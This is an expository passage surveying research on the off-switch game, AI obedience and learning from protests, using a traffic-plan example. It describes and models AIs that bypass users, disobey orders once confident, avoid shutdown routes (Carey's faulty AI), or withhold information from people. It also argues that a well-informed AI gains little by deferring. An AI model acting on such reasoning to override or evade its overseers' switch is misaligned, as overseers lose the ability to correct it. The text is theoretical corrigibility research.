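Suppose she has asked 25 households that the AI has not observed, and she presses if their average is below zero. The average of 25 households varies around the city's true average with a standard deviation of 2, so her answer is a much better guide than a single household's. With a spread of 2 instead of 10, the formula gives about 42 households, instead of 8, as the number the AI should observe before it stops deferring to her. Once it has observed 10,000, Δ is about −0.31. She would then press about 31% of the time only because her 25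 households were unrepresentative.

If the AI had also observed all 25 of her households, she would have no evidence of her own to contribute. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives a general result about such cases. In its model, the person and the AI want the same outcome, but each sees only part of the situation. A solution is the pair of strategies, one for each, with the highest expected payoff.

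The AI can always defer to the person with the switch without loss if she has observed everything useful that it has, and it never needs to defer if it has observed everything useful that she has. This holds even if neither knows the whole situation. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the person knows her own preferences and the AI has nothing to add. An AI with pooled evidence about a city is closer to the second, however public-spirited the person is.

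Often the user and the AI each know something the other doesn't. The paper illustrates this with a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but the AI doesn't. The AI has code to delete the files that is compatible with only one version, and it knows which one but cannot tell her. All four combinations of operating system and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

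| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. If she has version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI can do better by running the older code without asking the user and consulting her only about the newer code. Running the older code gains 3 or loses 1. When the AI asks about the newer code, she refuses on version 1.0, which gives 0, and approves on version 2.0, which gives 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies gives more. The AI bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational, shares its objective and knows something it doesn't.

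The resident who judges by her 25 households ignores the fact that the AI proposed the plan after looking at its own evidence. If she knew that it had observed 10,000 households and took this into account, she would almost always approve. The AI would then lose very little by deferring to her, but she would hardly ever press the switch. The paper also considers people who, like her, infer nothing from the AI's behaviour. Giving such a person better information can lower the payoff, so an AI that could choose what she saw might have an incentive to keep her less informed.

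### Why more communication can reduce deference

Restricting what an AI knows in order to make it defer more can have the opposite effect. In the formula for a randomly chosen household, less evidence does mean more deference, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* includes an example in which it means less. An assistant has to decide whether to fix the bugs in a programmer's code, which helps novices but can harm experts' work unless there are many bugs. If the assistant can distinguish few, some and many bugs, it asks the programmer unless there are many. If it can tell only whether there are few bugs or more than a few, it asks only when there are few. It therefore defers less, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

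Giving the person more information can fail in a similar way. Consider a variant of the file example with three versions of the operating system. When the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI always asks. When she can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the pair run the code in every case except the one where it would do serious damage, but only if the AI sometimes acts on its own.

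If the AI can tell the person everything it has seen, it can always defer to her, because she then knows at least as much as it does. It never needs to defer if she can tell it everything she has seen. The same would be true if every resident reported every relevant fact to the AI in a consultation. The closer a consultation came to this, the less reason the AI would have to let residents switch it off.

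Limited communication can make an AI defer less than it would with no communication. In the paper's example, the AI can see which of three situations holds, and the person can see which of four conditions holds. In the first two situations, the action is usually disastrous, but a different condition makes the action good in each. In the third situation, the stakes are mostly small. Under one of the four conditions, the action is very good in every situation.

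If the AI can't send a message, its best strategy is to always wait. The person doesn't know which situation she is in, so she approves only under the condition that is good in all of them, and the average payoff is 7.5. If the AI can send one of two messages, it can tell her whether she is in the first or the second situation, and she can then also approve under the condition that suits that situation. The AI has no message left for the third situation, so it acts there without asking. The average payoff rises to 9.75.

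With the payoffs as printed, the AI could also earn 9.75 by always waiting and using one message for two situations. Raising one of the small payoffs by half breaks the tie in favour of acting. With a third message, the AI could describe every situation and again always wait. The third situation can be made arbitrarily likely, so adding one message can take the AI from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

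In these examples, a person who knows the AI's strategy can work out what it must have seen from the fact that it waited. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the same explanation and proposes rewarding an AI for keeping its switch available, separately from the task. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* covers only a single round with free human feedback, and it leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. Its examples show that deference need not change steadily with knowledge when both sides have private information.

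### Obedience over many rounds

An AI that serves one person for a long time can also learn enough to stop obeying her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this. In each round, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot then decides which action to take. Each available action has features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. The weights, written θ, stay the same from round to round, and only she knows them.

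She is more likely to order an action the more it is worth to her, and β again measures how error-prone she is. The robot estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes whichever action is best according to its estimate, even if she ordered a different one.

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot does what a person orders. Their "autonomy advantage" is the robot's expected reward minus that of a robot that follows every order. The best possible robot acts on the average of its belief about θ, and its autonomy advantage is never negative. This extends to many rounds the result that listening does no harm on average. Both results require the robot's model of the person to be right.

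Their Theorem 2 shows that if the robot's estimate of θ converges to the truth, the autonomy advantage approaches its maximum, which is the difference between the reward from perfect orders and the reward from the orders she gives. Obedience approaches the probability that her order is the best one available, because in the long run the robot does what she says only when it would have done the same thing without being told.

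By Theorem 3, the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes mistakes, each order rules out every θ under which a different action would have been better, so the ordered action is also best on the robot's average over the remaining values. If she makes mistakes, a robot that learns θ will eventually recognise some of them and disobey.

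Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. The robot estimated θ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that made the orders it had seen most probable. As it learned, its autonomy advantage grew and its obedience fell, until it followed only the best orders. When the person was more error-prone, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to appear, because it learned less from her orders.

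The same thing would happen with a crowd of people who never make mistakes about their own interests. About 54% of households in the city would approve the plan. An AI that had learned the aggregate and listened to the households one by one would go ahead each time, so it would do what the household wanted about 54% of the time. It would agree with every household only if the plan left none of them worse off. Milli and colleagues' robot disobeys a person to give her more of what she wants, but an objector in the city gets less of what she wants when the AI disobeys her.

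### Missing features

These results assume that the robot knows which features matter to the person. Milli and colleagues gave some of their simulated robots too few features and others too many. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been. Its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that followed every order. A robot with extra features was more obedient than one with the right model, and it eventually reached the maximum advantage because it could learn to give the irrelevant features no weight. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far safer than including too few.

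For example, a traffic AI whose model has no feature for noise at night might interpret complaints about sleep as mistakes about travel time. More complaints would not teach it about noise.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should follow almost any first order, because there is nearly always some θ that makes the order the best choice. So the robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been the only one it had received. If it often would have chosen differently, its list of features is probably wrong, and it stays obedient. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

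Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that a robot using it chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, because the mistake changes the overall size of the weights but not their proportions. The theoretically best robot also relies on its prior belief about θ, so the same misjudgement can change what it does. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but err on the side of obedience for now.

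### Assistants that learn by training

Since 2025, researchers have trained assistants in much richer settings, though few have measured obedience as Milli and colleagues did. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the person knows the design, so the assistant has to infer it from more than 10^400 possibilities. Working with a simulated person on houses it had not seen before, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from about 71% to 80% and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

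The assistant also learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest. It was still unsure what the person wanted when it responded to this correction. Laidlaw and colleagues evaluated the assistant by how much of the house was finished, how much work the person did and how much the assistant built. These measures don't show whether the assistant becomes less responsive to corrections as it grows surer of the design. Comparing its responses to the same correction early and late in a build would directly test the pattern that Milli and colleagues found.

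Other recent work is theoretical or computational. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* examines when an agent prefers to ask a human. The less rational the agent believes the human to be, the more uncertain it has to be before it asks, and in the simplest cases the relationship is nearly linear. The rule of thumb for an AI serving many people has a similar form, since deference ends at a value of τ² proportional to the spread. Benavoli and colleagues leave a version of their game with repeated interaction to future work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still relies on *The Off-Switch Game* and *Should Robots be Obedient?* for the claim that overconfidence weakens deference.

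An AI could also learn to defer for a reason unrelated to uncertainty about preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI repeatedly chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight, and it learns from rewards when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case of this setup with a single decision. Because the incentive to defer comes from the rewards, it can persist after the AI has learned what people want, but only while the rewards still favour asking.

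## When does a protest still tell the AI something?

A protest gives a well-informed AI new information only if it differs from the protest the AI expected. Suppose the traffic plan now covers a region of ten million people, each with a separate utility, and the AI has observed 10,000 of them. As before, its estimate of the average benefit is m = 1, the spread is s = 10, and its remaining uncertainty is τ = 0.1. It therefore expects about 4.6 million objectors, give or take 40,000.

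If 1,000 people protest, the AI learns almost nothing, because it already believed that about 4.6 million had reason to. It would learn nothing new even if all 4.6 million marched. If every objector marched and nobody else did, the AI would learn something from a turnout of 4.7 million, because that would imply an average benefit of only 0.75. The plan would be bad for the region as a whole only if more than 5 million people objected, which is ten standard deviations above what the AI expects.

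In practice, most objectors stay at home. Suppose the AI expects one in a thousand objectors to turn out, or 4,600 protesters. A protest of 1,000 is then smaller than expected and counts slightly in the plan's favour. A protest of 9,200 is twice the expected size, which could mean that more people object than the AI thought or that objectors are keener to march. If the AI's estimate of the turnout rate could easily be wrong by 20%, it should attribute nearly all of the surprise to the turnout rate. Its estimate of the average benefit would fall only from 1 to about 0.985.

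*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* describes protests that became less informative over time. Between 1989 and 1991, 42 mass demonstrations took place on Mondays in Leipzig, East Germany. The article argues that they undermined the regime by making public some of what had been hidden about it. Once people knew this, the demonstrations had less left to reveal, and they slowly died out.

### Giving the switch to a group

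The AI could give the off switch to a group instead of one person. Suppose k new people, picked at random, press it if their average utility from the plan is below zero. Their differences partly cancel out, so s² in the formula for Δ becomes s²/k. The table shows how large the group must be for the AI to do better by deferring to it than by acting at once, with the estimate again fixed at 1.

| People the AI has observed (n) | Smallest group worth deferring to (k) |
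|---|---|
| 8 | 1 |
| 100 | about 130 |
| 1,000 | about 11,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

For large n, the group must contain about (n·m/s)² people, so it must be a hundred times as large when the AI has ten times as much evidence. Even then, the AI gains almost nothing. Once it has observed 10,000 people, a perfectly accurate verdict from the whole region would be worth less than 10⁻²⁴ units per person.

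A refusal outweighs what the AI already knew only when the group has about a million people. A group of 10,000 would have as much evidence as the AI, but a binding verdict replaces the AI's evidence instead of adding to it. If 10,000 new people refused the plan, an AI that combined both samples would still expect an average benefit of about 0.49 and would want to go ahead. The 10,000 people it observed first would gain 10,000 units between them. A group of a million that refuses will most likely do so narrowly, with an average loss of about 0.01 each, for a total loss that matches the first group's gain.

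However, the AI loses very little by deferring to a large group. Δ is −0.46 for one person, −0.16 for a group of 100 and −0.001 for a group of 1,000. For a group of 10,000, the loss is less than a trillionth of a unit, because such a group would almost never refuse a plan with this average benefit. A tiny reward for deferring would make the AI accept the group's decision, but that would do little for the 4.6 million objectors, since the group would almost certainly approve the plan.

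### Headcount and intensity

These groups decide by average utility, but most votes count the people on each side. In the normal model the two methods give the same result, because more than half of the people object exactly when the average is below zero. They can give different results if gains and losses differ in size. Suppose 60 people would lose 1 unit each from a plan and 40 would gain 3 each. The total is 120 − 60 = +60, although a majority would vote to stop. An AI that knew these figures and maximised the total would go ahead. If it had to follow the vote, the group would miss an average gain of 0.6 units per person.

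If the AI doesn't know the figures, it can't work them out by counting objectors. The count would still be 60 if the 40 supporters gained only 1 unit each, but the total would then be −20. To tell the two cases apart, the AI has to learn how much people care.

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote about this "intensity problem" in 1956. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, models one way people might solve it. Two candidates compete for the votes of three people, two of whom prefer one policy and one the other. The candidates know which policy each voter wants, but not how much. A voter who cares little gets 1 unit of benefit from her preferred policy, and a voter who cares a lot gets more than 2, so one voter who cares a lot outweighs two who care little. Before the candidates choose their policies, each voter can spend money or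 time on something the candidates will see, such as donating or attending rallies.

In the equilibria that Hill analyses, only people who care a lot take the costly action, so candidates can learn from it how strongly voters feel. The candidates then sometimes propose the policy that only one voter wants, which can raise total welfare even though it leaves the majority worse off. An AI that adds utilities could use costly protest in the same way, but it would have to be careful not to treat silence as indifference. In one of Hill's equilibria, some of the majority never take the costly action even when they care a lot, and the candidates have to rely on their prior beliefs about how much those voters care.

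### Who turns out

Protesters choose themselves, so the AI can't treat them as a random sample. In the region of ten million people, objectors lose an average of 7.6 units each. If the AI did treat protesters as a random sample and learned their losses, about 1,300 typical objectors would bring its estimate below zero, because their losses would cancel the 10,000 units gained by the people it had already observed. Almost any plan on this scale has that many objectors, so the AI would stop nearly all of them.

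Suppose instead that the AI knows how people decide whether to protest. If protesting is so difficult that only people who would lose more than 20 units do it, the AI should expect about 179,000 protesters. If the plan's average benefit were zero, there would be about 227,500, which is 27% more. The number of objectors would rise by only 9%, from 4.6 million to 5 million. When protesting is this difficult, the number of protesters is therefore more sensitive to the plan's average benefit than the number of objectors is.

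But the number of protesters is also more sensitive to other things, such as the spread of benefits. If the average benefit were still 1 but the spread were 10.5 instead of 10, there would again be 227,500 protesters. The AI could treat the larger protest as evidence against the plan only if it knew the spread to well within 5%.

So far, protesters have revealed only their own losses. They may also know facts that matter to everyone, such as whether lorries will use the new route at night. Economists' models of protest are mostly about this kind of information. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a political leader who judges a policy partly by the size of the protest against it. Some people with extreme preferences protest whatever they know, to sway the leader. Other extremists stay at home, hoping that an uninformed leader will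 decide in their favour. People who are nearly indifferent don't think protesting is worth the effort. Only moderates who care enough to act decide whether to protest based on what they know. The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes the policy if the remainder is large enough.

In the traffic case, a household that would lose 30 units because its bedrooms face the new route may protest whether or not it knows anything about lorries. A household that would gain or lose very little probably won't protest even if it has seen the lorry schedules. The AI may therefore never learn what either household knows. *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (Lohmann, 1995) adds that a policymaker also learns from people's decisions to stay at home. The AI did so when it expected 4,600 protesters and only 1,000 came.

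Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, use altruism to explain why someone would go to the trouble of protesting when one person in ten million has almost no chance of changing the outcome. In a population of n people, the chance that one more protester tips the decision is roughly proportional to 1/n, but a better decision benefits all n people. For someone who cares about all of them, the expected benefit of protesting therefore doesn't shrink as the population grows.

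In the model, people who enjoy protesting always turn out, and people who find it too great a burden never do. Those in between turn out only if their information favours the protest, so only their turnout informs the policymaker. The burden of protesting can help, because it keeps some people at home unless they have a reason to come. Removing it, or making everyone care more about the result, can leave a protest with almost no information.

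Ekmekci and Lauermann also explain why protests are often one-sided. Large protests against new highways and airports are common, but few people march in favour of them. In a version of the model with two possible protests, a policymaker who leans strongly towards one policy will see an informative protest only in favour of the other. An AI that is inclined to go ahead with its plan should therefore expect the plan's supporters to stay quiet, and it shouldn't take their silence as evidence that there are few of them.

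### When listening fails

Listening does no harm on average if people's behaviour is fixed, but people may behave differently when they know that the AI is only listening. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, finds that this change in behaviour can make a protest uninformative. If each person's private information is too imprecise, a protest can't pool it, however many people are informed and even if their conflict with the policymaker is small.

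Suppose, for example, that the AI will drop the traffic plan only if it is at least 80% sure that the plan is bad, while residents would want it dropped if the probability that it is bad is above 50%. Each resident privately judges whether the plan is bad and is right 60% of the time. Residents who think it is bad protest and the others stay at home, so the AI learns from the turnout.

A resident who thinks the plan is good should ask what she would believe if the turnout were right at the point where the AI changes its mind, because only then does her decision matter. The AI would be 80% sure that the plan was bad, which is odds of 4 to 1. Her own impression that the plan is good multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.6, which lowers them to 2.7 to 1. She would then be 73% sure that the plan was bad and would want it dropped, so she should protest despite her impression. Everyone else who thinks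 the plan is good should do the same, so the AI can no longer learn anything from the turnout.

If impressions were right 85% of the time, her impression would lower the probability to 41%, and she would stay at home. In this example, a protest can inform the AI only if impressions are right more than 80% of the time.

Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, argue that the failure arises because the policymaker cannot commit to a rule. If the policymaker could promise to change the policy at a certain turnout, the protest would work like an election, which generally pools people's information. With a fixed rule, a turnout at the threshold need not be strong evidence that the plan is bad, so people have less reason to disregard their own impressions. An AI that lets a set number of protesters stop it may therefore learn more than an AI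 that only listens to them. The formula for Δ leaves out this benefit because it assumes that people respond to the switch the same way whatever the AI does.

The same paper also finds that people can overcome the problem by talking to one another first. In the traffic example, four neighbours who talked and found they all thought the plan was good would be only 44% sure that it was bad, even when the AI was about to give way. They would stay at home, so turnout would depend on what people knew.

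Battaglini and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. When participants' interests conflicted more with the policymaker's, their protests carried less information and the policymaker paid less attention to them. Sharing information within groups made protests more informative. Participants also relied on their own information more than the theory predicted, so real protests may fail less often than the model suggests.

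A policymaker's confidence can have a similar effect. Ekmekci and Lauermann use the term "burden of proof" for the amount of evidence it would take to change the policymaker's decision. In their model, if the burden of proof is too large, the protest carries no information in the only equilibrium. Informed people can see that they are unlikely to change the decision, so fewer of them turn out, which gives the policymaker even less reason to respond. A small increase in confidence can make an informative protest collapse. An AI with τ = 0.1 and an estimate of 1 has a very large burden of proof. It might correctly conclude that protests against its plan contain no information, but its own confidence would be the reason informed people stayed home.

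Battaglini and Bénabou (2003) describe a similar contrast in labour disputes and suggest that it may be self-fulfilling. Some governments may pay little attention until a general strike paralyses the country, while in other countries the parties bargain much earlier.

More protest doesn't always lead to better decisions, even when people take it seriously. *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann, 1994) considers protests before a vote. Voting already combines some of what people know, and protests can add noise to the result.

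### Demonstrations and exaggeration

People can also mislead an AI about what they want. Fickinger and colleagues study this problem in a multi-principal assistance game where people first demonstrate a task to a robot, which then maximises the sum of their utilities. A person may gain by demonstrating something other than what she prefers.

The argument starts from a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 and extended to rules involving chance in 1978. A rule for collective decisions is "straightforward" if each person has a strategy that is best for her whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that a straightforward rule must restrict the decision to two possible outcomes, let a single person choose, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. Under any other rule, people can sometimes do better by adjusting their behaviour to what they expect from others.

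An off switch can avoid this problem because it has only two outcomes. If a majority of presses stops the plan, each person does best by pressing exactly when she objects. The problem arises when the AI also asks how much people care. Suppose it lets each of the 100 people in the earlier example report a gain or loss of up to 10 units and then adds up the reports. The 60 who would lose 1 each do best by reporting a loss of 10, and the 40 who would gain 3 each do best by reporting a gain of 10. The total then depends only on how many people are on each side. It comes to 400 − 600 = −200, so the AI stops a plan whose true total is +60.

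Demonstrations are open to exaggeration too. Fickinger and colleagues consider a common learning method that makes a robot's behaviour match the average features of the demonstrations it has seen. If two people demonstrate how fast a car should go, for instance, the robot drives at the average of their speeds. A person who wants 30 km/h and sees the other driver demonstrate 40 can get it by demonstrating 20. With more people or more features, she needs to work out which demonstration would bring the average closest to what she wants. The paper gives an algorithm that does this in polynomial time (the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem), so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect against exaggeration.

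Fickinger and colleagues tested such manipulation in an earlier version of the paper, using a small grid world with three features that people could value. One simulated person valued the first two features about equally and the third not at all. Her best strategy was to demonstrate honestly when the other person valued only the first feature, but she did better with a misleading demonstration when the other person valued only the third. If people behave this way, the AI gets its least reliable information when they disagree most.

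The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. They did this by sending messages that were both extreme and numerous.

### Making it costly to mislead

Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions that have consequences of their own. If the robot learns about speed from people's daily commutes, a driver who wants 30 km/h but drives at 20 to influence it will be late for work. Let w be the weight she gives to these direct consequences relative to the robot's later behaviour. If utilities are whole numbers between 0 and R, they show that every rule is straightforward when w is greater than R. In a single choice, a misleading demonstration loses her at least one unit of utility, multiplied by w, and she can gain at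 most R by influencing the robot.

If utilities needn't be whole numbers, w must exceed R/g, where g is the smallest gap in utility between anyone's best option and her next best. A person who is almost indifferent between her top two options loses little by misleading the robot, so w must be larger to keep her honest.

A smaller weight can still help. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and each person's utilities add up to 1. If the other two vote for a person's second and third choices, voting for her favourite produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, it wins outright. With utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, switching gets her 0.4 rather than 1/3.

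Now suppose she also receives the utility of whichever option she votes for, with w = 1. Switching is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and voting for her favourite is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, so she votes honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences for which manipulation can pay falls from 1/3 to 1/9. (The earlier version gives 1/9 as the size of the reduction, but working through the example supports the later figure.)

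Repetition has the same effect as a larger weight. If a person's best option is worth 1 and her next best is worth 0.9, she loses at least 0.1 each time she chooses a worse option to mislead the robot. She can gain at most 1 from a single action by the robot, so misleading it more than ten times would never leave her better off. If the robot watches her make several hundred choices, nearly all of them will be honest.

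Honesty isn't enough, because a person's top choice doesn't show how she ranks the other options. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. A robot can learn the best option by watching one perfectly rational person, but when it watches several, it may keep choosing the wrong option indefinitely.

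Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people take turns and carrying out each person's choice only the first time she makes it, so that she works through her options in order of preference. The robot then learns more, but still not everything. With m options, the best possible total can exceed what the robot achieves by a factor that grows roughly as √(m log m). Fickinger and colleagues describe their settings as fairly simple and the general problem of manipulation as open.

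### Discounting a protest as strategic

In these demonstrations, a driver who misleads the robot gives up something that an honest driver doesn't, but a protester gives up the same afternoon to march whether or not they exaggerate. Having to give up an afternoon keeps away people who care very little, but it doesn't penalize misleading the AI.

An afternoon's march also matters much less to a household facing years of traffic than the AI's decision does. In the grid world of Fickinger and colleagues, the person with an incentive to mislead became honest only when the direct consequences of her demonstration to the robot counted about a hundred times as much as the robot's behaviour. The AI therefore has good reason to suspect that protesters exaggerate.

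Applying the same discount to every protest can lead the AI to go ahead with a plan that does more harm than good. Suppose 60 people would lose 3 units each and 40 would gain 3 each, for a total of −60. If all 60 report their losses honestly but the AI assumes they have doubled them, it halves the reports, calculates −90 + 120 = +30, and goes ahead. The discount undercounts the losses of people who report honestly and gives those who expect it a reason to exaggerate more.

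Protesters may exaggerate how much they would lose from a plan, but they usually would lose something. With only two outcomes, a person who would gain from the plan has no reason to pretend she would lose, unless she hopes to be paid off or wants to bargain over something else. The AI can therefore distrust protesters' figures and still believe that they object. To estimate their losses, it can look at choices that would be expensive to fake, such as whether people on similar streets pay for thicker windows or move away.

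An AI that puts every unexpectedly large protest down to strategy has adopted a rule under which no turnout could change its mind. That rule is correct only if protests would be equally large whether the plan was good or bad. Ekmekci and Lauermann note that politicians often dismiss protesters as paid or as having ulterior motives, and sometimes such claims are true. But the share of protesters who would have come anyway is a quantity the AI has to estimate, and it can get it wrong. (Some protesters may also be claiming a right not to have the plan imposed on them, in which case how much they tell the AI is beside the point.)

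The AI can sometimes avoid judging motives. If protesters say that lorries will pass their bedrooms at three in the morning, it can check the delivery schedules and measure the noise. Even if a protest by 1,000 people is far too small to change the AI's estimate of the aggregate, it may reveal something the AI never measured in the 10,000 people it observed.

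## Can the AI be confident about the aggregate and still be wrong?

The AI that observed 10,000 of the region's ten million people was nearly certain of the average because it assumed that its readings shared no error. Suppose it used a study of homes with thick windows to predict how much traffic would disturb people. It would underestimate most people's losses by a similar amount, and the average would be wrong by that amount whether the AI took 10,000 readings or ten million.

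This reference's calculation extends easily to such a shared error. Let κ be its standard deviation, so the AI's readings may all be too high or all too low by about κ. If the AI starts with a flat prior and allows for the error, its remaining uncertainty satisfies

τ² = s²/n + κ²

Observing more people shrinks s²/n but leaves κ² unchanged. With a spread of s = 10 and κ = 1, τ falls from 1.41 after 100 people to 1.005 after 10,000, and no sample can bring it below 1. Even readings of the whole region give an estimate no more accurate than exact readings of s²/κ² = 100 people would.

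The AI can't detect the error from how its readings vary, because an error that shifts every reading equally leaves the differences between people unchanged. It would need an outside check, such as comparing its forecasts for earlier plans with what residents said once those plans were in place.

### Deferring to the public

The table shows what an AI with practically unlimited readings would gain or lose by deferring. The AI still estimates the average benefit at 1, and a group again presses the switch if its average utility from the plan is below zero.

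| Shared error (κ) | Chance that the plan is bad on average | Δ for one random person | Smallest group worth deferring to | Δ for the whole region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | −0.45 | about 1,800 | +0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.42 | about 130 | +0.08 |
| 2 | 31% | −0.31 | 10 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 40% | +0.13 | 1 | +1.15 |

With κ = 1, the AI should defer to the region but not to one person. One person's refusal would lower its estimate only from 1 to 0.91, because the refusal is far more likely to mean that she is unusual than that the AI has misread everyone. Deferring to her is worthwhile only if κ is above about 3.5, so the AI must doubt its own readings much more to defer to one person than to defer to the region. At κ of about 3.5, unlimited readings are no more informative than exact readings of eight people, the number at which the AI in the city stopped deferring to one household.

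The public's verdict is valuable here because people know their own utilities and aren't affected by the AI's error. When the AI's 10,000 readings had no shared error, a verdict from the whole region was worth almost nothing to it. With κ = 1, the verdict is worth 0.08 per person, or about 830,000 units across the region.

Protests also become more informative. The AI still expects 4.6 million objectors, but the margin is now 400,000 either way, so 5 million would be only mildly surprising. When τ was 0.1, the protest twice the expected size barely moved the AI's estimate. With κ = 1 and the same doubt about the turnout rate, that protest lowers the estimate to about −0.2, and the AI drops the plan.

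All of this depends on the AI allowing for the error. An AI that ignores it will calculate that its estimate is ten standard deviations above zero, and will conclude that a vote would gain nothing. In fact, the plan has a 16% chance of being bad on average, and when it is, the average loss is about 0.5 per person, or 5 million units in total.

### Juries that share their evidence

A large jury's reliability also depends on whether its members share errors. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that if jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. For example, if each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 98% of the time.

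*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) argues that this independence requires each juror to have separate evidence, as if each had viewed the crime scene from a different place. Real jurors usually see the same evidence in court. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror hears about the hair. If we knew that a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit, we would infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

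In this model, jurors are independent only once the evidence is fixed, and each has a better-than-even chance of interpreting it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal interpretation, so its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, 101 jurors who each interpret it correctly 60% of the time reach the right verdict about 88% of the time. A larger jury can't exceed 90%.

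Unanimity doesn't help either. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, a unanimous guilty verdict from a jury of ten million would leave a 10% chance of innocence. A court that required 95% confidence could never convict on such evidence.

Dietrich and List contrast this with earlier models in which jurors follow opinion leaders or a few schools of thought. In those models, a larger jury still approaches certainty as long as the votes aren't too closely correlated, only more slowly. Likewise, the AI can overcome independent errors by observing more people, but a shared error limits what it can learn no matter how many people it observes.

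The public can also share misleading evidence. Before a plan starts, residents have to predict how it would affect them, and they may all have read the same inaccurate leaflet. Suppose the AI has κ = 1 and the residents share an error unrelated to the AI's. A verdict from the whole region is then worth having only if the standard deviation of this shared error is below about 0.88. If the residents instead believed the AI's forecast, they would repeat its error and approve the plan, so asking them would gain nothing.

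### An AI with the wrong model

The table gives the AI an accurate idea of how wrong it might be. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines AIs that have no such idea. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games.)

In Carey's basic game, an AI chooses between a risky action and a safe one that is always worth 1 to the person it serves. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which, so the action either gains her 2 or loses her 50. There is a 90% chance that the AI has the right formula. Otherwise, a programmer's sign error has given it 2 + 52θ, and it doesn't know that its formula could be wrong.

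A faulty AI believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders and however much it learns about θ. In 5% of games, the AI is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50. These games lower her average by 2.5. She never gains more than 2 in any game, so her average is negative whatever she does.

Letting her order a shutdown before the damage happens doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey. Under the AI's formula, continuing is worth more than shutting down for either value of θ. The AI is uncertain about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would correct the sign.

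Carey then makes the AI obey a shutdown order automatically. The person can now order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the AI does something else. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can take a route that gives her no chance to order a shutdown, it will, and her average is negative again.

Rewarding the AI for shutting down creates other problems. A large reward makes even a working AI shut itself down at once. A reward equal to what the AI expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch would leave the AI slightly worse off. But if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts, the faulty AI avoids it.

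Carey also finds a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed for detecting missing features. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions that the AI can't tell apart. The AI predicts her choices perfectly and passes the trial, but when it acts, it always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the AI will ignore every later order to shut down. Similarly, a traffic AI that records cars and lorries in one category might predict complaints well for years and then send lorries down a street whose residents had accepted only cars.

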